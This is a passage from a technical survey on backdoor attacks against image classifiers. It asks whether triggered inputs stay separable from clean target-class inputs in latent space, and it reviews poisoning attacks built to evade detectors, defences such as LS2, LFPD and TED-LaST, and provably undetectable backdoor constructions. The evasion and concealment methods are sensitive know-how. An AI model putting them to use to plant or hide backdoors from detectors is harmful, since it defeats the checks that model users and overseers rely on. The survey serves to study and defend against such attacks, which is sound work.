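The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images. The last two columns give the ASR after a defender applied Spectral Signatures and retrained the network.

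| Attack | ASR, random images | ASR, boundary images | After filtering, random | After filtering, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% | 93.6% | 0.5% | 20.2% |
| Blend | 89.7% | 86.5% | 43.7% | 55.7% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 3 to 6 points without any contradictory labels. The higher ASR after filtering suggests that more poisoned images escaped the detector, but this is only indirect evidence of reduced separation.

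He and colleagues report similar gains for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, but those comparisons are less reliable. Their ASRs for random selection, 76.5% and 97.5%, are identical to those Qi and colleagues reported using a different network and more poisoned images. The figures that He and colleagues list as ASRs under STRIP, 0.7% and 21.3%, match the percentages of poisoned samples that Qi and colleagues reported as detected.

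He and colleagues explain the lost ASR with a simple model. Two classes fill two discs of radius r in a latent space with two dimensions. The attacker takes one source-class point, and the trigger moves it a distance s towards the target class. A support vector machine then draws the boundary with the widest margin. Let D be the final distance of the poisoned point from the centre of the target class, d its distance from the centre of the source class, and θ the angle between the trigger's direction and the line from the source centre to the poisoned point. With many clean samples:

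- the poisoned point's squared outlier score approaches 4D²/r²
- the ASR increases with s·cos θ − (d + r)/2

The boundary lies halfway between the edge of the source disc and the poisoned point, (d + r)/2 from the source centre. The second expression is how far the trigger moves the centre of the source class past that boundary.

For example, suppose r is 1, the class centres are 10 apart, and the trigger moves points 3 straight towards the target. If the attacker poisons the point at the source centre, it lands at 3 and the boundary falls at 2. Triggered source points then lie between 2 and 4, so the ASR is 100%. If the attacker instead poisons the source point nearest the target, it lands at 4 and the boundary falls at 2.5. The poisoned point is then a less extreme outlier, 6 from the target centre instead of 7, but only about 80% of triggered source points cross the boundary.

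He and colleagues conclude that stealth trades off against effectiveness. In their model, though, this trade-off depends on the trigger having a fixed effect. If the trigger moved points by 10 instead of 3, source points would land inside the target disc with the same distribution as clean target-class points, and the ASR would be 100%. A real network learns the trigger's effect during training, so it could in principle learn to move source points this way.

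Under the model, the losses may have a common cause. An image near the boundary already resembles the target class, so the network needs only a weak response to the trigger to fit the target label. That response may be too weak for a typical test image. Regularization samples also limit how strongly the network responds to the trigger. In both cases, the attacker reduces separation by training the network to rely less on the trigger, and the training loss does not reward moving triggered images into the target class's distribution.

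Designing the trigger to do this in advance is difficult. Xia and colleagues, who altered only the data, matched the target class in one network, but the match did not carry over to another.

### When resemblance makes the backdoor work

In contrastive learning, a poison-only attacker can achieve a higher attack success rate (ASR) when triggered images blend with clean target-class images in latent space. Li et al. (2023) increased the trigger strength and tracked both the ASR and the blending, measured as the share of triggered images among the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images. The ASR rose to about 100% and then fell, and the share of triggered neighbours followed a similar path.

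Without labels, training links the trigger with the target class only if the network represents both the trigger and the object in each poisoned image. If the trigger is too faint, the poisoned images have little in common beyond their class, while a trigger that is too strong hides the object and breaks the link to the class.

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 98.3% with one contrastive method and 66.7% for a supervised attack that used the same kind of trigger and also poisoned only target-class images. This is direct evidence that less separation does not always mean a lower success rate.

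The advantage did not hold for every method and dataset. With another contrastive method on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 61.5%. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it was between 42% and 48% with all three methods, compared with 98.4% for the supervised attack. The attacker also depends on the victim choosing contrastive learning.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent poison-only attacks have mostly tried to use fewer poisoned images. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.01% of the training set, or five images on CIFAR-10, and reached an ASR of 99.4%. They optimised the trigger on a separate network so that triggered images from all classes would have similar representations. Because the images come from every class, the trigger tends to gather them in a sparse region between the classes. Training the victim model then only has to move the decision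 boundary slightly to include that region in the target class.

The design favours a compact group of triggered images at the edge of the target class, where there are few clean images, which is nearly the opposite of blending in. One formula in the paper would pull triggered images towards the centre of the target class, but the algorithm doesn't use it. Feng and colleagues found that two of three detectors usually caught fewer than 10% of triggered inputs, but did not measure the distance between triggered inputs and clean target-class ones.

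Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, reached an ASR of 95.7% on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, all correctly labelled members of the target class. They chose the trigger to stand out as much as possible from natural variation in pixels. If δ is the pattern and Σ is the covariance of natural images, they maximise:

- δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ, with a limit on the change to any one pixel

This quantity is large when the pattern changes images in ways that natural images rarely vary. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so under a simple model of that similarity, the best pattern alternates between light and dark at every pixel.

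A trigger that is conspicuous in the pixels may not be conspicuous in the last hidden layer, because the network can discard the difference in earlier layers. But neither attack encourages this. Their high ASRs show that a few images can create a strong backdoor, but not whether a poison-only attack on an ordinary supervised classifier can do so with little or no separation.

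## Has the separation gone, or do certain detectors miss it?

Attacks designed to blend in reduce the separation between poisoned and clean target-class samples in the last hidden layer, but they don't remove it, and how much remains depends on the network and the dataset. Several later defences catch these attacks. Some change the training so that the two groups move apart, and others find the backdoor outside the last hidden layer. Most of these results therefore don't show that earlier detectors missed a large separation.

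### What ordinary training leaves behind

In *LS2*, Peng, Yang and colleagues ran Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch on PreActResNet-18, a different network from the one Qi and colleagues used. They trained it in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, then applied the four standard detectors. The best, SCAn, removed 11.3% of Adap-Blend's poisoned images and 6.0% of Adap-Patch's. Most of the detectors did no better than deleting 225 images from the target class at random, which would remove about 4.4% of the poisoned images.

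On GTSRB, the same detectors removed 43–54% of Adap-Blend's poisoned images and 27–34% of Adap-Patch's. These rates show separation only if the detectors removed a smaller share of the clean target-class images. Spectral Signatures probably did, because in Qi and colleagues' own GTSRB tests it removed a similar share of Adap-Blend's poisoned images and about 18% of the clean ones.

Detection also depends on how much of the training set is poisoned. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *TED-LaST* that SCAn caught no triggered inputs from Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, with 0.3% of the training set poisoned. They also built a similar attack that poisoned 1%, with partial triggers in training and some correctly labelled triggered images. Its attack success rate was 69.7%. The precision and F1 score they report imply that SCAn caught about half of the triggered inputs and flagged about 5% of the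 clean ones.

These results agree with those of Qi and colleagues, who fitted a boundary for Adap-Blend and still found a difference between the groups. None of these results shows a separation as large as an ordinary backdoor's.

### The same data can separate under a different loss

Peng and colleagues' own method, LS2, makes the separation much larger by changing the labels that the network trains on. An ordinary label gives probability 1 to one class. Label smoothing moves some of that probability to the other classes. With K classes and a smoothing rate α, the labelled class gets 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. LS2 gives each image its own rate:

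- Train for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1 for every image. At each epoch, record the margin between the score of the image's label and the highest other score.
- Average each image's margins. A high average means that the network learned the image quickly.
- Rescale the averages so that the slowest image gets α = 0 and the fastest gets α = 0.2.
- Continue training with the new labels, then run a detector on the last hidden layer.

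The network learned the poisoned images of both attacks more slowly than clean images, so the poisoned images tended to get lower rates. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each detector removed on CIFAR-10. "Constant" means α = 0.1 for every image throughout training.

| Detector | Adap-Blend, ordinary | Constant | LS2 | Adap-Patch, ordinary | Constant | LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
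| Activation Clustering | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.7% | 33.3% | 72.7% | 5.3% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| SCAn | 11.3% | 13.3% | 72.7% | 6.0% | 32.0% | 54.7% |
| SPECTRE | 2.6% | 66.7% | 82.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |

If SPECTRE deleted 225 images from the target class, as in Qi and colleagues' tests, then with LS2 it removed 123 of Adap-Blend's poisoned images and only about 2% of the clean ones. The total variation distance between the poisoned and clean training images would then be at least about 0.8.

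LS2 didn't simply uncover a gap of this size that ordinary training had left. Peng and colleagues show that smoothing adds a term to each image's loss, where y is the image's label, w_y and w_k are weight vectors in the last layer, and h is the latent representation:

- (α/K) · Σ_k (w_y − w_k)·h

This term penalises the lead of the labelled class over the others, and the penalty grows with α. The total loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the smoothed label. With ten classes, the labelled class should then lead each other class by a score of about 3.7 if α is 0.2, and by about 5.3 if α is 0.05. The lead is a linear function of h, so a network that fits both labels must give the poisoned image and the clean target-class image different values of h. Ordinary training does not require this, because both images have the same label.

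In an experiment without any poison, Peng and colleagues randomly divided the clean images of each class into two halves and trained with α = 0.1 for one half and 0.7 for the other. In a two-dimensional plot, each class split into two visible groups. Because the division was random, the network must have memorised which images had which labels. A new image belongs to neither half, so this kind of separation can't carry over to test images. The LS2 removal rates were also measured on training images, so part of that separation could come from memorisation too.

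Peng and colleagues predict that a larger difference in smoothing rates produces a larger separation. But when they raised the highest rate above 0.2, Spectral Signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE removed fewer poisoned images. This is likely because the clean images also differ in learning speed, so a wider range of rates spreads them out too.

The effect of constant smoothing is harder to explain. It treats poisoned and clean images alike, so Peng and colleagues expected it to barely change the distance between them. But SPECTRE's removal rate for Adap-Blend rose from 2.6% to 66.7%. Smoothing makes classes more compact, so it may have made a small existing gap large relative to the variation within the class. If so, this is the study's best evidence that ordinary training had left a difference the detectors missed. However, the network was retrained from scratch, so it could also have learned the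 trigger differently.

#### When detectors disagree

Constant smoothing can also make one detector fail while another still works. Peng and colleagues built Adap-SIG, an attack against LS2 that adds a faint wave pattern to images from the target class. Because these images are correctly labeled, the network doesn't learn them unusually slowly. Each training image gets only some of the pattern's 16 pieces, while test images get all of them.

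One detector's failure is weak evidence that the separation has gone. When training images had 14 of the 16 pieces, SPECTRE removed 92.7% of the poisoned images after ordinary training but only 2.0% after training with constant smoothing. SCAn, however, removed 72.1% of them under constant smoothing, slightly more than the 65.1% it removed after ordinary training.

Adap-SIG was harder to detect when training images contained fewer pieces of the trigger, but the attack also succeeded less often. With half the pieces, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 78.2% to 41.7%, and SPECTRE removed 46.7% of the poisoned images after ordinary training and 60.0% with LS2.

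#### Pulling triggered images together

Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024), in *LFPD*, create separation more directly. Their defence finds the ten clearest corners in each image and compares the small windows around them with those in other images. Two windows match if they are less than half as far apart as the next-best pair. The more windows match, the more similar the images count as being. During training, the defence adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

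- β · Σ s_ij · ‖h_i − h_j‖

Here s_ij is the similarity of images i and j, and the last factor is the distance between their latent representations. The defence sets s_ij to zero unless the images are more similar than any pair of trusted clean images from the same two classes. Images with the same trigger often exceed this threshold, so the penalty pulls their representations together. The regularization samples help the defender because they belong to other classes and pull the poisoned samples away from the target class.

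The defence then fits a Gaussian distribution to the trusted representations of each class and flags outliers. On CIFAR-10 it caught every poisoned image from TaCT, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of clean images. Even if all the false alarms were in the target class, they would make up only about 3% of it, so the total variation distance between the poisoned and clean target-class representations was at least about 0.97 for each attack. Guo and colleagues chose the detection threshold using the true labels, which makes the result too optimistic as a test of a defence but doesn't affect the conclusion that the two groups were separate. In plots, the poisoned images moved further from the clean ones as β rose from 0 to 0.5.

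Xia and colleagues' penalty did the opposite, drawing triggered images into the target class. LS2 and LFPD show that the same poisoned data can produce very different amounts of separation under different losses, so separation depends on both the data and the training.

### Finding the backdoor somewhere else

TED-LaST, the defence that Mo and colleagues propose, tracks an input through all the convolutional and linear layers. At each layer, it ranks a set of clean reference images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A real speed-limit sign should have other speed-limit signs nearby in most layers. A stickered stop sign that the network classifies as a speed-limit sign may be surrounded by stop signs in the early layers, so the nearest speed-limit sign ranks far down the list there.

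The list of ranks describes the input's path through the network. TED-LaST gives more weight to layers where the predicted class forms a clear group, then checks whether the path is unusual for that class. The threshold allows about 5% false alarms. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean inputs, the results were:

| Attack | Precision | F1 | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged |
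|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend | 94.0% | 93.7% | about 93% | about 6% |
| Adap-Patch | 94.8% | 92.9% | about 91% | about 5% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Mo and colleagues' earlier method, TED, compared each path with clean paths from all classes and had F1 scores of 69.4% and 79.3%. They also found that adding clean images from even one other class to the comparison made detection worse, which supports comparing triggered inputs with the target class alone.

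However, the results don't show that the groups were separate in the last hidden layer. The experiments with Xia and colleagues' penalty showed that earlier layers can retain differences that the last one doesn't. TED-LaST could catch the network described earlier that replaces a triggered image with a generated target-class image. That network has no separation in its last hidden layer, but a stop sign with a sticker would still resemble other stop signs before the replacement. Mo and colleagues' plots also show that, at most layers, the ranks of the hardest Adap-Patch inputs to detect overlapped considerably with those of clean target-class inputs.

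#### Testing the model's weights

*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests whole models and needs no clean or triggered images. It divides the network into a feature extractor and a classifier, then searches for two artificial representations for each label. The classifier assigns both to that label, but the second is also chosen to make all other labels as unlikely as possible. The paper describes this as measuring latent separability, although the method doesn't compare the representations of triggered and clean inputs.

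BARBIE then mixes representations of two labels, A and B, and finds the smallest share of A at which the classifier assigns both labels equal probability. This share is the relative competition score. A low score means that A's representation easily dominates B's. BARBIE computes the score for every pair of labels and checks for patterns that are unusual in clean models.

Suppose the classifier is just the last layer. If A's representation gives A a lead of a over B, and B's representation gives B a lead of b over A, the relative competition score is:

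- b / (a + b)

The score depends only on the leads, so directions in latent space that don't affect the output don't affect the score either. In the worked example, only the network that moves triggered inputs to (8,4) has any separation, but BARBIE would compute the same scores for it as for the network that moves them to (4,0), because both have the same last layer.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 models and 14 attacks, including attacks designed to suppress latent separation. Compared with seven other detectors, it raised the average true positive rate by 11% for attacks that keep correct labels and by 43% for attacks with a different trigger for each image. The results are evidence that many backdoors leave signs in the weights, but they don't show how far apart triggered and clean target-class inputs were.

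#### Splitting the data with another model

A defender can also look for labels that don't fit the images. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* uses CLIP, a public model trained on pairs of images and captions, to estimate the probability of each training label. If an image shows a stop sign but its label is "speed limit", CLIP should give the label a low probability. The defence flags the 10% of images whose labels CLIP gives the lowest probabilities.

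This check misses poisoned images with correct labels, so the defence also flags the 10% of images with the lowest loss after the victim's network has trained for five epochs. It then trains the network to forget the labels of all flagged images, using CLIP's predictions as a guide. The experiments included a variant of the wave-pattern attack that, like Adap-Blend, hid half of the trigger's pieces and lowered the opacity of the rest. The defence reduced this attack's ASR from 95.9% to 2.4%.

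Neither the CLIP check nor the loss check uses latent representations. The loss depends only on the network's output. CLIP could catch poisoned images by their wrong labels even if their latent separation from the target class were zero. But on a dataset of house numbers, where CLIP recognised only 13.4% of images correctly, one attack kept a success rate of 100%.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* proposes HARVEY, a defence that trains a network to specialise in the backdoor. HARVEY first trains an ordinary network and selects the half of the data with the lowest loss, which should contain most of the poison. It trains a second network on that half and makes it forget the clean-looking half, then uses this network to repeat the selection. After 20 rounds, the second network has a very strong backdoor and gives poisoned images a much lower loss than most clean ones. HARVEY uses an earlier version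 of this network to recover clean target-class images that were selected by mistake, and trains the final model on the clean data.

On CIFAR-10, HARVEY isolated at least 98.5% of the poisoned images from six standard attacks and reduced the attack success rate to below 2% with both main networks. None of the six attacks was designed to make poisoned images blend in with clean ones. In another test, an attacker who knew about the defence added many copies of one clean image, which doesn't affect latent separation.

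HARVEY might do worse against Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch because it relies on the network learning poisoned images easily. Peng and colleagues found that the network learned them more slowly than clean images in both attacks. Guo and colleagues tested another defence that uses the loss to isolate poison. It caught all of Adap-Blend's poisoned images but also flagged 99.2% of the clean ones.

### Is a trigger different from a natural feature?

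Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a defender can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other images with hats as cats. The poisoned pictures were plausible because some cats do wear hats.

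An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the photograph as "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence needs some assumption, and they list latent separation as one that attackers can violate.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the average model output on images with the feature, such as the margin by which the model favours the given label, when exactly k other training images have it. The strength of the feature is:

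- s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if one more training example containing it changes the model's output a lot. To illustrate this, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, relabelled them, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They assume that the backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They argue that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one.

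That justification is less convincing for attacks designed to blend in, because an attacker may accept a weaker trigger if it is harder to detect. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch both weaken the trigger in training, so the trigger could have only modest strength when measured on training images, even if the final attack works well.

The main argument is about whether a defender can recognise a feature as malicious, and it doesn't imply that triggered inputs and clean target-class inputs have similar latent representations. A dog with a hat could be far from clean cats in latent space even if nobody could tell whether an attacker or a photographer had put hats on the cats in the training data. Conversely, a class can contain two natural groups, such as close-ups of tennis balls and photographs of matches, so finding two clusters doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

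In the tennis ball example, the trigger is the feature that defines the class, so the model may recognise triggered images and clean target-class images in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues don't measure the latent distance between the two groups. Under Tang and colleagues' stricter definition, the example wouldn't count as a backdoor, because a benign model also assigns the altered image to the target class.

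## What do provably undetectable backdoors show about separation?

Provably undetectable backdoors show very little about latent separation, because the proofs concern a tester who has the model but no triggered inputs, and measuring separation requires comparing triggered inputs with clean ones. In one of these constructions, triggered inputs lie far from clean target-class inputs in the last hidden layer, even though no efficient test of the weights can reveal the backdoor.

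### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the formal definitions that later work uses. It compares models from an honest trainer, who runs a given training algorithm, with models from an attacker, who runs a different algorithm that also produces a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that the model gives it the other label. The classifiers have two classes, so the target class is whichever one the model did not choose for the original input.

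A tester is any procedure that takes a model and reports whether it has a backdoor. The tester's advantage measures how well it tells the two sources apart:

- advantage = | P[reports a backdoor in an attacker's model] − P[reports a backdoor in an honest model] |

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter n, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. The two main versions differ in what the tester can see:

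- **Black-box undetectability:** the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.
- **White-box undetectability:** the tester has the full description of the model, including every weight.

If testers had unlimited time, their largest possible advantage would be the total variation distance between the attacker's models and the honest ones. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable even when that distance is close to 1, as long as no fast tester can find the difference.

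This distance is between two distributions of models, whereas latent separation is between two distributions of activations within one model. The tester can run the model on any input it can construct, but it isn't given an input that carries the trigger. The definition therefore doesn't specify what activations such an input would produce.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

The first construction of Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures and can add a backdoor to any classifier. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

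The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network outputs the label the attacker wrote into the input. Otherwise it outputs the original classifier's answer. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the input by changing a small part of it, such as the least significant digits of some pixel values.

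This backdoor is black-box undetectable if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, an assumption most cryptography relies on. Even a tester who has all the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. But that tester might recognise the signature-checking component, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable.

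Anyone who has a triggered input can immediately distinguish it from clean inputs, because the checking component outputs a negative result for every clean input and a positive result for every triggered one. At the layer that holds this result, the total variation distance between triggered and clean target-class inputs is essentially 1.

Whether the difference reaches the last hidden layer depends on how the attacker wires the final switch. One simple switch uses two hidden units and outputs "speed limit" if either is on:

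- Unit A is on if the signature is invalid and the original classifier answers "speed limit".
- Unit B is on if the signature is valid and the attacker requests "speed limit".

| Input | Signature valid? | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speed-limit sign | No | 1 | 0 | Speed limit |
| Stop sign, signed to request "speed limit" | Yes | 0 | 1 | Speed limit |
| Clean stop sign | No | 0 | 0 | Stop |
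| Speed-limit sign, signed to request "stop" | Yes | 0 | 0 | Stop |

The last hidden layer perfectly separates triggered inputs from clean target-class inputs when the target is "speed limit", but gives the two groups identical representations when the target is "stop". The backdoor is black-box undetectable in both cases. An attacker could also remove the separation for both targets by adding a signature check to the network described earlier, which swaps in a generated target-class image. A black-box undetectable backdoor can therefore have full separation in the last hidden layer or none.

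Fine-tuning on clean data also leaves the component unchanged if it ends in a unit that stays off for all clean inputs, because small changes to the component's weights then don't affect the loss on that data.

### A backdoor hidden in random features

The second construction is white-box undetectable, but it applies to a much narrower kind of model. A random Fourier feature classifier has one hidden layer with m units. Unit i computes:

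- φ_i(x) = cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

An honest trainer draws each g_i from a standard Gaussian distribution and each b_i uniformly between 0 and 1, then trains only the output layer. The attacker first chooses a secret vector v and draws each g_i so that g_i·v is very close to a half-integer, such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding v to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign:

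- φ_i(x + v) ≈ −φ_i(x)

The output is the sign of a weighted sum of these features, so the prediction also flips. The attacker can run the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Under that assumption, no efficient tester can distinguish the attacker's g_i from ordinary Gaussian vectors, even if it has all the weights and the training data.

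Goldwasser and colleagues correctly point out that spectral methods such as those of Tran and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues will fail. These methods fail because the training data contains no poisoned samples to find, so their failure isn't evidence that triggered inputs lack latent separation from clean target-class samples.

In fact, the construction separates triggered inputs strongly. Random Fourier features are designed so that the product of two inputs' features approximates a measure of their similarity:

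- (2/m) φ(x)·φ(x′) ≈ exp(−2π²‖x − x′‖²)

The right-hand side is never negative. This approximation must also hold on clean data in the backdoored model, because anyone could compute the similarities, and a noticeable change would reveal the backdoor. The trigger reverses the sign of every feature, so a triggered input has negative similarity to clean inputs of both classes.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.3 between members of the same class and 0.1 between members of different classes. A simple version of the output layer compares an input's average similarity to each class:

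| Input | Similarity to target class | Similarity to source class | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean target-class input | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Clean source-class input | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Triggered source-class input | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The model gives the triggered input the target label because the input is even less similar to the source class than to the target class. The model is equally confident about the triggered input and the clean target-class input, but their representations are very different. The sign of the similarity to the target class distinguishes them if the similarities are larger than the error from using a limited number of features. The total variation distance between triggered and clean target-class representations is then close to 1, even though the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

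Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a white-box undetectable backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network's weights vary slightly more along one secret direction, and the trigger moves inputs in that direction. Detecting the extra variation is a sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem, which researchers believe is hard when the signal is weak enough.

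### Extensions to larger networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki et al., 2024) extended white-box undetectability to general networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., May 2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., May 2026) presented attacks on modern image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) gave a guarantee that holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland et al., September 2026) implemented the random-feature construction in working code.

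| Work | Models | Assumption | Guarantee | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any trained network, obfuscated before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | White-box, against efficient testers | None (theory only) |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | White-box, compared with a noisy copy of the clean model | ASR, accuracy, detectors, clean activations |
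| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer | Detecting the changed weights is hard | Conjectured, not proved | ASR, accuracy, defences |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability | White-box, against all testers, up to a small error | Distances between outputs |
| Collins and colleagues | Random Fourier features | Lattice problems are hard | The one Goldwasser and colleagues proved | Weights and outputs |

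None of these measurements compares the latent representations of triggered inputs with those of clean target-class inputs.

#### Obfuscated networks

Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally large programs with the same behaviour it came from. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating their signature check but concluded that this would not be enough for white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the honest trainer also obfuscates the network before releasing it, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. The backdoored network then only has to look like an honestly trained network that has been obfuscated.

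The method converts a network into a logic circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Known methods of obfuscation are far too slow for practical use. The new network's hidden layers would carry out steps of the obfuscated circuit, so even if separation were measured there, it would be hard to compare with separation in an ordinary classifier.

#### Pre-trained classifiers with added noise

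Choudhary and colleagues start from a trained classifier and change only the fully connected layers at its end. For a selected column w of a weight matrix, they compare two versions:

- clean reference: w + η
- backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here η is random noise with variance τ² in every direction, s is a secret direction, and ξ is a random number with variance σ². The attacker then optimises a faint trigger that moves an image's features along s. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a Vision Transformer.

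The proof shows that any efficient tester's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider. This result is weaker than the negligible advantage in the original definition. It also requires σ²/τ² to be small compared with k√(ln d / N). Here d is the layer's width, k is the number of nonzero entries in s (in a suitable coordinate system), and N is the number of altered columns.

The tested models don't meet this condition in any useful sense. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d is 512, k is 22 and N is 10, so the threshold is about 17. Choudhary and colleagues report that σ²/τ² is at least 419 times k, which puts it above 9,000. They argue that this is compatible with the theorem because the ratio of σ²/τ² to k doesn't grow systematically with layer width, but a statement about ever wider layers gives no guarantee at a fixed width.

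The proof allows the tester to know the original weights, so the tester could see the problem by subtracting them and measuring what remains. For each altered column, the squared length of the remainder would be about 512τ² in the clean reference, but would average more than 9,700τ² in the backdoored ResNet-18.

Even a plain accuracy test would often detect the backdoor. The backdoored ResNet-18 averaged 78.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 86.8% for the reference model. The backdoored Vision Transformer lost only 0.2 points, so the test would not detect its backdoor.

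Three existing detectors did poorly, with an average advantage of 0.12. One of them, FeatureRE, searches for triggers that produce a separate group in latent space. In most settings it flagged either all of the models or none of them, so its failure is not evidence that triggered inputs were not separated from clean ones there.

Eggen and colleagues object that nobody would normally train the noisy reference model. Choudhary and colleagues reply that this model makes almost the same predictions as the original, so any sound detector must classify it as clean. That reply holds if a detector is judged only on whether a backdoor exists. A model-sharing platform could instead flag every model with this kind of noise, and the platform would lose little if honest developers never add such noise.

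The design gives some reason to expect separation. In ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer, the attacker changes only the output layer, so the trigger shifts the ordinary penultimate representation. The optimisation also favours shifts at right angles to the image's clean representation. A stickered stop sign would keep most of its stop-sign features and gain an extra component, like the additive trigger in the earlier two-dimensional example.

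Choudhary and colleagues measured how strongly clean representations point along s. The average cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, ranged from 0.11 to 0.31 across nine combinations of network and dataset. They did not report this similarity for triggered inputs or compare triggered inputs with the target class.

#### Directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues instead get the secret direction from a linear classifier trained to distinguish the source class from the target class in latent space. They keep the largest entries of its weight vector and strengthen the network's response along that direction. The trigger then pushes source-class images across the boundary between the two classes.

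With this choice, the original proof no longer applies, because a tester could estimate the direction from data. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detection is still impractical for someone who cannot train clean models for comparison, because trained weights already contain strong patterns that could hide an added one.

The results vary greatly between pairs of classes. For one pair of blood-cell types, the trigger never worked on the clean Vision Transformer but worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one. For automobiles and trucks, it already worked 91% of the time on the clean model, compared with 95% on the backdoored one. Tang and colleagues' stricter definition would therefore exclude most of the second result.

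A trigger that moves images towards the target class might bring them closer to it than one that moves them in a random direction. But if it moved them only along that direction, every other difference between their original class and the target class would remain. A stronger response to the trigger could also push the images well past the genuine members of the target class. Attack success rates don't show which of these outcomes occurred.

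#### Undetectable even with unlimited computation

Bogdanov and colleagues consider networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be integers. The attacker changes only how the first layer's random numbers are drawn.

The total variation distance between the attacker's models and the honest ones is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the bound is roughly 0.1. No tester can have a larger advantage in telling them apart, however long it runs. This bound needs no cryptographic assumption, unlike the separate result that nobody without the secret can efficiently find inputs that exploit the network as well as the attacker's do.

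Unlike the others, this backdoor gives the attacker a secret vector z such that x and x + z produce unusually similar outputs, even though the inputs are far apart. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer than its outputs for two different boots.

An altered speed-limit sign would therefore stay close to the original in latent space. But the original was already a speed-limit sign, and the trigger does not make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, so the small distance is not evidence that the usual kind of backdoor could avoid separation.

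#### Working code for random features

Collins and colleagues implemented the random-feature backdoor using only the Python libraries numpy and scipy. Adding the secret vector to an input reverses the features, so their code contains no explicit check for the trigger. Statistical tests on the weights and model outputs detected no difference between backdoored and clean models.

A limited set of tests cannot show that every efficient test would fail, and Collins and colleagues did not try to reproduce the proof that detection is as hard as the lattice problems. Their work does suggest that an attacker would not need specialised cryptographic software. The features are still reversed, so the separation described above remains.

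### Testing inputs instead of models

If the assumptions hold and the model meets a proof's conditions, no efficient scan of the model before use can reliably find the backdoor. A search for latent separation has the same limit because it would need triggered inputs that the defender doesn't have.

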